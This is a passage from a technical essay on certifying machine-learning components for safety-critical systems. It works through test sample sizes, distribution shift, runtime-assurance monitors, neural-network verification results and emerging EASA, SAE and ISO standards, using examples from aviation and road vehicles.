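n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²) = 7.601 ÷ 0.000288, or 26,393.

If the network misses 10% of the signs in such a sample, the developers can be confident that it misses no more than 11.2% in use. If the images were independent, that rate would leave about one sign in 10,000 unconfirmed, which is half the limit.

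The inequality holds for any distribution, so it requires more data than the problem needs. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, with which about 6,800 images would be enough near an error rate of 10%. He also sets δ in proportion to the safety target, but the two are unrelated, because the target limits how often the alert may fail and δ limits how often a test of this size would give the developers a misleading result.

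The images also have to be independent, so they cannot be consecutive video frames. One image from each of 26,393 separate encounters with a sign would meet this condition, which would require about 13,200 flights at two signs per flight.

Developers with that many encounters could keep all twelve images of each and check directly whether the system confirmed the sign. To show that the system meets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, with the same one-in-a-thousand risk of being misled, they would need about 34,500 encounters without a failure. This direct check requires somewhat more data than Pai's calculation, but it does not assume independence within a sequence.

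### The same arithmetic for a catastrophic condition

Suppose, again for illustration, that the twelve-image arrangement protected against a catastrophe and might fail to confirm no more than one sign in a billion. The limit is then 200,000 times stricter, but the accuracy requirement for the network hardly seems to reflect this:

| | Minor condition | Catastrophic condition |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per sign | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ |
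| Highest miss probability per image, if images are independent | 0.124 | 0.020 |
| Miss probability chosen to leave a margin | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Resulting probability that a sign is not confirmed | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Share of fully correlated encounters that uses up the margin | 1 in 670 | 1 in 10 million |
| Failure-free encounters needed for 95% confidence | 15,000 | 3 billion |

On paper, a network that finds the sign in 99% of images would beat the target for catastrophic failures by a factor of more than 100. But someone would have to show that the twelve images fail together in no more than one encounter in ten million, and a test set of ordinary size is too small for that. Testing the confirmed result directly would take 1.5 billion flights at two signs each. Aviation's ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe would also rule out a design with only one channel.

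Hoeffding's inequality is even less practical for very small error rates, because halving the tolerance ε quadruples the number of samples required. With ε at 10⁻⁹ and the same δ, it requires 3.8 × 10¹⁸ images. Counting failure-free cases is far more efficient at this scale but still requires three billion of them.

Pai's method is therefore convincing for a minor condition, where engineers can check the result against the original target. For a catastrophic condition, developers might reach the accuracy that the formula requires, but they could not test the resulting safety claim.

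### When conditions change

An average can hide a dangerous condition even if the images within each encounter are independent. Suppose one encounter in twenty is in low sun, where the network misses half the images, and it misses 7.9% in all other conditions. The average miss rate is 10%, which meets Pai's requirement. But in low sun the system fails to confirm 39% of signs, so overall it fails on about 1.9% of signs, nearly a hundred times the limit.

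If the airline then adds winter flights and low sun becomes twice as common, the average miss rate rises from 10% to 12.1%. This is still below 12.4%, the highest value the formula allows, but the system now fails on 3.9% of signs. Developers are most likely to monitor the average, which can change only modestly while the system's failure rate doubles.

Such a change in the inputs is called distribution shift. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) say that it often triggers the failures of learned components. They include these failures in a probabilistic model of the whole system and update the network's confidence level during operation as the inputs move away from the training data. Pai proposes describing the operational domain carefully and claiming a constant miss probability only for as long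 as the distribution is likely to remain stable. He also suggests including abnormal inputs in the distribution, which is sensible but requires an estimate of how common they are.

Another approach sets a separate limit for each situation. *CUBICS* (2026) divides a component's operating conditions by rain, wind and time of day into eight situations. The overall risk is the average of their separate failure probabilities, weighted by how often each situation is likely to occur. If the weather changes, an analyst can replace the weights without repeating the tests. The paper tries the method on 5,000 simulated operating cycles with assigned failure rates, so it tests the calculation and not a real detector.

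Separate limits for each situation require more data. If each of eight situations needed Pai's 26,393 images, the total would be about 211,000. Ordinary recordings would also contain few images of a situation that makes up 1% of use. Testers can collect extra images of rare situations and then, as Zhao explains, weight the results by how often those situations occur in use. This works only for situations that someone has identified in advance.

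Runway detection shows how much a large dataset can differ from an input distribution. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents about 110,000 synthetic images of runways at major airports. It improves on an earlier version that covered only airports with a single runway, although 80% of commercial traffic uses airports with two or more. It also uses different airports for training and testing, so that a network cannot score well by having seen the same runway before.

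An error rate on these images would still not be a failure probability in Pai's sense. The developers sampled aircraft positions evenly from the permitted approach region, so positions near its edge are as common as positions near the centre, which is unlikely in airline landings. They also rendered the same viewpoints with several image sources, so the 110,000 images show at most about 30,000 different views. All the images show optimal weather, partly because some of the sources cannot produce night scenes or bad weather, so a detector's score on this dataset does not give its error rate in fog or darkness.

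### Whether confidence scores can serve as probabilities

Many networks attach a confidence score to each answer. If those scores were reliable probabilities, engineers could estimate the risk of error on each image as it arrived, without waiting for failures. A network's scores are well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct.

Developers have to measure calibration too, and the 3/λ rule applies to that measurement. To confirm that a score of 0.999 means an error rate below one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 independent answers with that score and no errors among them. Scores can also be well calibrated on average but far too high in one kind of weather. Multiplying the scores of twelve similar images again assumes that their errors are independent.

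*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) evaluates the accuracy and calibration of networks that locate the four corners of a runway. Three networks had typical mean errors of 1.46 to 10.59 pixels with an alternative output stage, and 0.50 to 0.80 pixels with the paper's own. The latter errors are small, but a mean does not measure how often an error is large enough to endanger a landing. The researchers also cropped each image around the runway, so the figures exclude cases where an earlier stage fails to find the runway. Even if none of the 1,261 validation images produced a dangerous error, and the images were independent and representative, the test would only support an upper limit of about 2.4 × 10⁻³ dangerous errors per image.

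Conformal prediction avoids relying on the raw scores. Developers run the network on a set of labelled images and set a margin around its answers wide enough to contain the true answer with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies this method to the box that a network draws around a runway. The guarantee holds however the network works internally.

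The guarantee holds on average over images like the ones used to choose the margin, so it can fail when conditions change. With n labelled images, the standard method cannot give a useful margin for an error rate below 1/(n + 1). A claim of about one error in ten thousand therefore needs about ten thousand labelled images, and a claim of one in a billion would need about a billion.

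## Architectures that move the target to another component

Nobody can test a neural network to a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Some designers accept that the network will make dangerous errors more often than that, and add simpler components to catch them. The network controls the aircraft or vehicle while a runtime monitor checks its behaviour, and if the monitor detects a problem, a switch gives control to a fallback. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, attributes to Sha in 2001. The network still has to be good enough to be useful, but the strictest requirements apply to the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

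*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to justify trust in the fallback. Some designers verify the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback in advance. Others leave the fallback unverified, but the system computes and checks the fallback's manoeuvre during operation and can always return to the last one it found safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a design with such runtime checks is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks occasionally output unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the check and on the model that predicts how the aircraft will move.

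### One cycle of the monitor

Suppose that a neural network steers a delivery drone at 20 metres per second and the drone must stay inside a permitted zone. The fallback brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. One cycle has four steps:

1. The monitor reads the drone's position and speed.
2. It calculates how far the drone could still travel if the fallback took over now.
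3. If the boundary is farther away than that, the network keeps control until the next cycle.
4. Otherwise, the switch disconnects the network and the fallback brakes.

The monitor has to act before the drone is 50 metres from the boundary, because taking a reading, processing it and applying the brakes all take time. If this delay is half a second, the worst case is that the network accelerates the drone towards the boundary at 4 metres per second squared throughout the delay. The drone then covers 10.5 metres, reaches 22 metres per second and needs another 60.5 metres to stop. With 5 metres added for errors in the measured position, the monitor has to act 76 metres from the boundary. If the delay were one second, the distance would be 99 metres.

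If the fallback brakes and then lands the drone, the monitor has to act while there is still enough distance to brake, enough battery charge to land, and clear ground within reach.

### The failure rate of the combination

An accident now requires a dangerous error by the network and a failure to stop its effects:

hazard rate = rate of dangerous errors × P(monitor or fallback fails, given such an error).

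If the network makes a dangerous error once in a thousand hours and the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the second factor can be at most

10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

The fallback's required probability of failure on demand, 10⁻⁶, is ten times stricter than the lowest that IEC 61508 allows for a single safety system, and it also has to cover hardware failures. If the fallback develops hidden failures at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, technicians would have to test it every two hours to keep the average probability of a hidden failure at 10⁻⁶. That would leave no allowance for other causes of failure.

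Showing a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about three million dangerous errors that the monitor and fallback handle without failing. If testers waited for the network to make them, at one per thousand hours, they would need three billion hours, as long as it would take to test the whole system directly. To save time, they have to create the errors on purpose, for example by sending false commands in a simulator. A better network also reduces the number they need:

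| Dangerous errors per hour | Error-free hours needed to show this | Allowed failure probability of monitor and fallback | Failure-free injected errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

Each row gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, and a company with a few hundred drones and a good simulator could complete the tests in the last row. An assessor who is 95% confident in each of the two limits can be at least 90% confident in the product of the two limits. But the injected errors have to resemble the real ones. A simulator can easily produce a sudden wrong turn, whereas a network's own errors tend to occur in particular conditions, such as low sun, which may also affect the monitor.

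### Shared sensors and blind spots

The second factor in the formula is the monitor's failure probability at the moments when the network is wrong, which can be far higher than its average. Imagine that the monitor uses the same camera as the network, and that dirt on the lens causes one in a hundred of the network's dangerous errors. If the dirt also blinds the monitor, the hazard rate is at least

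10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

ten thousand times the target, however reliable the monitor is with a clean lens. To meet the target, shared causes would have to account for less than one dangerous error in a million.

The drone's monitor can avoid most of this because it can check the hazard directly. It needs a position, a speed and a stored map of the zone, but not the network's camera images or an explanation of why the network turned. If its satellite receiver loses the signal, it can order a landing. The separation fails if the network navigates by the same receiver, since one wrong position could then cause errors in both.

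An unseen pedestrian is a much harder case, because the car continues at a normal speed in its lane and nothing in its position or commands reveals the mistake. The monitor needs its own perception system to find the pedestrian, and that system will also miss people. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in a thousand and their misses are independent, the second catches 99.9% of the first one's misses. But both may miss the same people, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. If nearly all misses involve people in dark clothing at night, and each detector misses one in ten of those people, the second catches only about 90% of the first one's misses.

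Designers can give the second detector an easier task, such as using radar to brake for any solid object in the car's path, without having to recognise a person. It would also brake for some harmless objects, and might react too late to someone stepping off the kerb.

### A second channel that may be free of faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which an assessor can multiply two probabilities without assuming that a system's two channels fail independently. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim it was free of faults. The requirement was only that it fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary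 system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

In the proof, B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system therefore fails only when A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so for a known p_A, learning that B has a fault does not change the probability that A fails on a given demand. The probability that A fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

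With two ordinary channels, the assessor has to estimate the probability that both fail on the same demand, and a demand that is difficult for one may also be difficult for the other. The formula then needs an extra term for how much this overlap matters, and that term is rarely known. The simpler formula does not count the benefit of a faulty B that would still have worked most of the time.

Dependence can return through the assessor's beliefs. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which also casts doubt on B. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both channels:

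C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates of p_A and p_B. With C at 10⁻⁵, P_A at 10⁻³ and P_B at 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ lowers their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays at about 10⁻⁵ because of C.

For a monitor that checks a continuously operating component, the corresponding limit is

hazard rate ≤ M + F_A × P_B,

where F_A is the component's rate of dangerous errors, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of undetected failures from anything the two share, such as sensors. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. Even at 10⁻⁴, a network with one dangerous error per thousand hours would have a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too high for a catastrophic failure condition. The network's own error rate would have to be below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and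 M well below 10⁻⁹.

This result suits the drone's monitor, which could be a few hundred lines of code that someone has proved correct. It doesn't help with pedestrian detection, because a learned detector almost certainly has faults. P_B is therefore close to 1, and the second detector barely reduces the calculated failure probability.

### Choosing what to monitor

Certified airliners already use monitors around conventional equipment, and Littlewood and Rushby discuss two incidents in which the choice of what to monitor caused trouble. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfers between tanks generated the right commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its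 alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

In May 1997, an Airbus A300 operating as American Airlines Flight 903 went into a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft was actually rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. It worked as specified, so proving it correct would not have prevented the incident.

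This architecture can generally produce false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm per million checks means about one every 28 hours. A false alarm may make a delivery drone land unnecessarily, but a sudden switch to another controller could be dangerous when an aircraft is about to touch down. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that, unless a false alarm has mild consequences, the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause one may need to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Testing how often a faulty monitor would raise false alarms could allow a probability of about 10⁻³ instead.

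### The ASTM standard

F3269, a standard from the standards organisation ASTM International, covers this architecture in aviation. The 2017 edition applied to unmanned aircraft, and *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) extends it to aircraft systems in general. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions that were not developed to the usual aerospace standards. The monitor and other protective parts must still meet design assurance requirements, and the standard also includes requirements for determining the safe boundaries. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including staff of the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explain the reasoning behind the revision.

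Aviation had already accepted a milder version of the idea. According to Littlewood and Rushby, an earlier edition of ARP4754B, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems, suggested that a level A system could combine a level C main channel with a level A monitor. The main channel would still have to meet all the level C objectives, many of which make little sense for a neural network, whereas F3269 allows the main function to be unassured.

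*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a presentation by the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, applies the 2017 edition to learned components. The company argues that a network may still behave unexpectedly, but that the architecture keeps this behavior from affecting safety. This is true only of unexpected behavior that the monitor can detect while the fallback can still recover.

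### The ACAS Xu networks

Developers can also try to prove that the network itself behaves safely, instead of relying on a monitor. The best-known early attempt concerned ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 internal units and about 13,000 adjustable parameters. It takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn.

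*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) searched these networks for inputs that would violate a stated property. Each internal unit outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged if it is positive. Once we know which case applies to every unit, the network is a system of linear equations. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to, and settling about a tenth of the units often determined the rest. If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including untested ones.

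| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved |
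| Six properties, each for one network | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 unfinished |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing. The researchers later judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The single violation in the last row was a real discrepancy with the original table, and they planned to retrain that network.

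None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid each other, which depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move in response. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion and found the compressed early prototype unsafe. Katz and colleagues' proofs also assume correct sensor readings and use rounded arithmetic, which can introduce errors. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) adds that their method works only for properties that can be written as linear combinations of variables.

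### What verification can handle in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams took part, and the main track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 24 sets. The best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The ACAS Xu networks are still included, but each of their 186 problems now has a time limit of 116 seconds. The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

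Network size is a poor guide to what these tools can prove, because many problems cover only tiny changes to one image. For the largest network, some problems cover changes to only a single pixel. The competition's vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

One set of problems comes from networks that researchers trained to be easy to verify. The network that does best against small changes classifies 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, a tool proved that the answer stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. These proofs cover only slight variations of photographs that someone has already labelled, so they don't show how often the network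 will be wrong on new photographs or in fog.

Another example is a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Nobody can write down a formula for every image a camera might take on a taxiway, so the researchers used a second network to generate the images. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for the surroundings. A proof then covers every image the second network can generate within the chosen limits, but a real camera may produce others. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach and recommends runtime monitors as a complement.

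The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 955 wrong or unsupported answers from one early prototype and 94 from the tool that came fourth. The winner had one, and the runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. One error in about 3,000 answers is a good record, but if that error was a false proof, it would be hard to justify a probability of imperfection much below 10⁻³ from a single tool's answer. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program could check.

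## Assurance rules written for machine learning

Proof tools cannot yet prove that a realistic vision network will be right in every condition it meets, so regulators and standards bodies are writing rules for building and testing these networks. Like DO-178C, the new rules mostly prescribe activities and evidence. Developers still have to work out how often the network may be wrong, and the aviation rules also limit how much harm its mistakes may cause.

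### What tracing and code coverage miss

DO-178C assumes that people write requirements in increasing detail and then write code from them, so that a reviewer can trace each piece of code back to the need it serves. In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards organisation for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee to address software that is not developed this way. The committee's report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), outlines what a new standard would need. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a later presentation to the FAA, identifies two obstacles. People cannot directly understand the design of a complex model, and they cannot trace the details it has learned back to what the aircraft needs.

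For the taxiway sign detector in Pai's example, a requirement might be to find a "No Entry" sign from 85 metres away. The next level of detail is the network's weights, a very long list of numbers. No single weight corresponds to a distance or the shape of a sign, so a reviewer has nothing to check against the requirement.

Code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network and is weak evidence that the network works. The program that runs a typical network repeatedly multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces negative sums with zero. A single photograph will usually make it execute every statement and take both branches of the test for a negative sum. That test has only one condition, so taking both branches also achieves full MC/DC, the coverage that level A requires. If someone then replaced all the weights with random numbers, the coverage would almost certainly stay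 at 100%, but the detector would be useless.

These problems become serious at level C, where DO-178C begins to require checks on the low-level requirements and the code.

### The European and American documents

EASA's approach grew out of joint research with Daedalean, a company that develops vision systems for aircraft. Their 2020 project examined how far existing guidance applied to neural networks, and Daedalean says it proposed "learning assurance" in May of that year. EASA adopted the idea in a December 2021 concept paper and expanded it in a second issue in March 2024.

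The concept papers sort applications by how much the AI does. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it works with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the severity of a failure, since even a Level 1 system could contribute to a crash if pilots follow its bad advice. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The consultation closed on 12 August.

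Concept papers are guidance, but in November 2025 EASA proposed binding rules to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will connect the general requirements to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

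EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal initially limits the criticality of AI systems and does not allow them to keep learning during operation. Developers have to define measurable performance indicators. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, the proposal excludes systems that could cause a catastrophe and sets out hazard classes from H1 to H5 and assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. The likelihood classes include "extremely improbable", which means less than once in a billion hours. As in existing aviation rules, this figure applies to a hazard, so a developer would still have to derive an error rate for the network.

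Manufacturers can use the August 2025 draft of ARP6983/ED-324, the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, only for learned components that the safety assessment places at level C or below. The model must also learn from labelled examples and stay unchanged in service. The standard does not cover information security or human factors.

The first SAE ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's page for its working group WG-114 still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples of how to apply it are due in June 2027.

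The FAA has a plan but no comparable set of objectives. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles, including an incremental approach and a distinction between models that developers freeze before use and models that keep learning. It gives no permitted error rates. An American research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), evaluates verification methods and finds that it is still unclear how to certify such functions with confidence. Its research ended in 2024, so it may not reflect the latest methods.

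### Learning assurance for a sign detector

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA's version is a W because data collection, training and checks on the trained model add strokes in the middle. The sign detector shows what developers must produce at each stage.

Assurance begins with the ordinary safety assessment. Pai found that an earlier assessment of the braking system had treated a missing alert as the same failure as losing the alert function. But a network can overlook a sign while all the equipment is working, so he listed missing alerts separately in the fault tree, alongside false alerts. The evidence from this stage is a severity class for each kind of error and a limit on how often it may occur.

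The developers then define the operational design domain, which has to describe the network's inputs as well as the aircraft's surroundings. In a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a one-metre-wide sign is about 20 pixels wide at 85 metres and 55 pixels wide at 30 metres. If most of the pictures come from 30 metres, the developers have hardly any data at 85 metres, the distance that matters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating the system's operating conditions into the model's data.

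The developers derive requirements for the data from the domain. EASA expects the training, validation and test sets to be independent of each other and representative of the operating conditions, with traceable sources and quality controls. Label errors matter because Pai allows the measured miss rate to differ from the true one by only 1.2 percentage points. If 1% of the test images have the wrong label, the measured rate could be off by nearly that much even without sampling error.

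Representative data can still include few examples of some conditions. If the domain has four kinds of lighting, four kinds of weather and five ranges of distance, there are 80 combinations. Pai's 26,393 test images, spread evenly, would give about 330 for each. A measured miss rate of 10% in one combination would then be compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 13%. That is precise enough to detect a network that misses half the signs in low sun, but not to confirm that a network meets the 12.4% limit in every combination.

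EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also discusses AI tools that organisations use in their own work. By its reasoning, another network that labels the images may not need qualification (formal evidence that a tool is trustworthy) if people independently check every label, but it does need qualification if nobody checks them.

During training, the developers record the data, settings and model version so that others can examine how they produced the model. They also compare the error rate on the training images with the rate on new ones. The difference is called the generalisation gap, and Pai gives a bound on it. A large gap suggests that the network has memorised its examples, but a small gap doesn't make it safe. A network that misses 10% of both sets has no gap, but it is a worse detector than one that misses 1% of the training images and 6% of the new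 ones, a gap of five points.

The developers use the separate test images for the final check on generalisation. Pai's sample size leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of a misleading result. If the team tries twenty candidate networks on the same images and keeps the best, the chance that at least one result is misleading can rise to 2%. The team therefore has to record how often it used the test set.

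Finally, the developers install the network on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because converting it to run there can change its answers. For example, the converted network might miss 300 images that the original handled correctly and find 100 that the original missed. On Pai's test set, the miss rate would rise from 10% to about 10.8%. If the images are independent, the chance of failing to confirm a sign would rise from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is still acceptable.

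Speed can matter more than accuracy. The detector needs twelve images in 1.2 seconds, but if the aircraft's computer can process only eight images per second, it gets nine. Finding the sign in at least six of nine images is much harder than in six of twelve. Even with the same 10% miss rate per image, the system would fail to confirm about one sign in 120, more than forty times the limit.

After approval, the operator monitors performance and looks for conditions that the data did not cover. Developers can retrain the network offline, but they have to introduce each new version through a controlled change process.

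### Cars and industrial systems

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a specification for AI in series-production road vehicles. It covers development errors, hardware faults, and wrong outputs from a working model, which fall under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. Developers must derive their performance limits from the vehicle's safety requirements, since the specification has no general table of permitted error rates for neural networks.

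Developers of a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images for automatic emergency braking, for example, need separate limits for missed pedestrians and false detections, because adjusting the network to reduce one usually increases the other. They have to justify their choice of data, report test results for relevant conditions such as darkness and rain, and show how the rest of the system limits the effect of errors. They use this evidence in an assurance argument for the vehicle's safety, and the manufacturer continues to check that argument against experience on the road.

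The ASIL D hardware target for unintended full braking, 10⁻⁸ per hour, is of little use in setting a limit on false detections. At 20 images per second, the network processes 72,000 images an hour. If every false detection caused full braking, the target would allow about one false detection in seven trillion images, a rate too low for anyone to verify by testing. The developers would instead have to require agreement over several images, confirmation by radar, or weaker braking, and then test the complete function.

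For industrial systems, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI by how well existing functional-safety methods can deal with it. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the report's classes I to III. The report also considers the AI's role, which can range from making decisions in a safety function to having no influence on safety. A network that opens a relief valve therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that only suggests when to service the valve.

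The classification does not show how often a network fails. A developer placing a pedestrian detector in class II has to argue that existing methods, combined with some additional ones, are sufficient. Whether they are is the main point in dispute for any large network. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn the report's general guidance into requirements.

### Numerical targets or process alone

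Pai expects regulators to require a failure-probability target for each learned component in addition to a development assurance level. The argument is that developers can follow every step of a process and still produce a network that misses one sign in ten. They normally correct known errors in conventional software, but they accept some errors in a network from the start. Someone has to decide how many errors are acceptable, because the quality of the process does not determine that number.

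In its presentation, the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. On the same page, it describes safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. These views are compatible if "correct" means that the model stays within its accepted error rate, but then approval depends on where the developers set the threshold. Pai writes that current guidance does not explain how to derive this threshold from a safety target or which performance measures to use.

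One argument against a failure-rate target for machine learning is Khlaaf's objection that an error rate does not reveal the design flaw behind the errors. Supporters of process assurance can add that aviation software has an excellent record without any such target. But people wrote that software from requirements. Learning assurance has no comparable record, so there is much less reason to trust it on its own.

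The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, that requirement would exclude most deep networks, however well they performed in tests. It is easier to meet if pilots only need to know when they can rely on the output.

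The strongest reason to require a number is that engineers can check it at the levels the joint standard covers. If losing the sign alert were a major failure condition instead of a minor one, the limit per sign would be a hundred times stricter, at 2 × 10⁻⁶. Under Pai's formula, the network could miss no more than about 6% of images, and a direct test of the confirmed result would need 1.5 million encounters without a failure. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each making five flights a day and passing two signs per flight, could collect these in about two years.

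The same fleet would need about two centuries for a hazardous condition. The committee presents its level C limit as a precaution with a new technology, but the limit also falls roughly where direct testing stops being practical. Up to level C, a developer who offers only process evidence is leaving out a failure rate that it could have measured. Above level C, a failure-rate target would be as hard to verify as it is for conventional software, and regulators would have to rely on a process whose effect on the failure rate is unknown.

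### The first certification project

Daedalean's traffic detector, which uses cameras to find other aircraft and alert the pilot, has come closer than any other product to testing these rules. It has two versions, PilotEye for airplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. Both are meant for level C, the highest level the joint standard allows. Daedalean applied for approval in December 2021, and the FAA and EASA are reviewing both versions at the same time. The regulators had completed two of four planned audits by June 2025, according to the trade publication AIN (2025).

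The expected certification date has moved several times. An old Daedalean timeline put certification in 2023. By mid-2025, it was expected at the end of that year. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said a traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, thought a system that warns pilots of a possible runway overrun might be certified first.

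In October 2025 the American pilots' association AOPA reported that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. Daedalean's chief executive told the association that nobody had begun testing the new concepts in practice before his company's project. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still described AI assistance for flight crews as an application being explored, and it listed no approved product among its recent work.

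Daedalean's old timeline also included a level B system for 2024 that would land the aircraft by itself in an emergency. The first issue of the joint standard would not cover that system.

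## Driverless cars: a target for the whole vehicle

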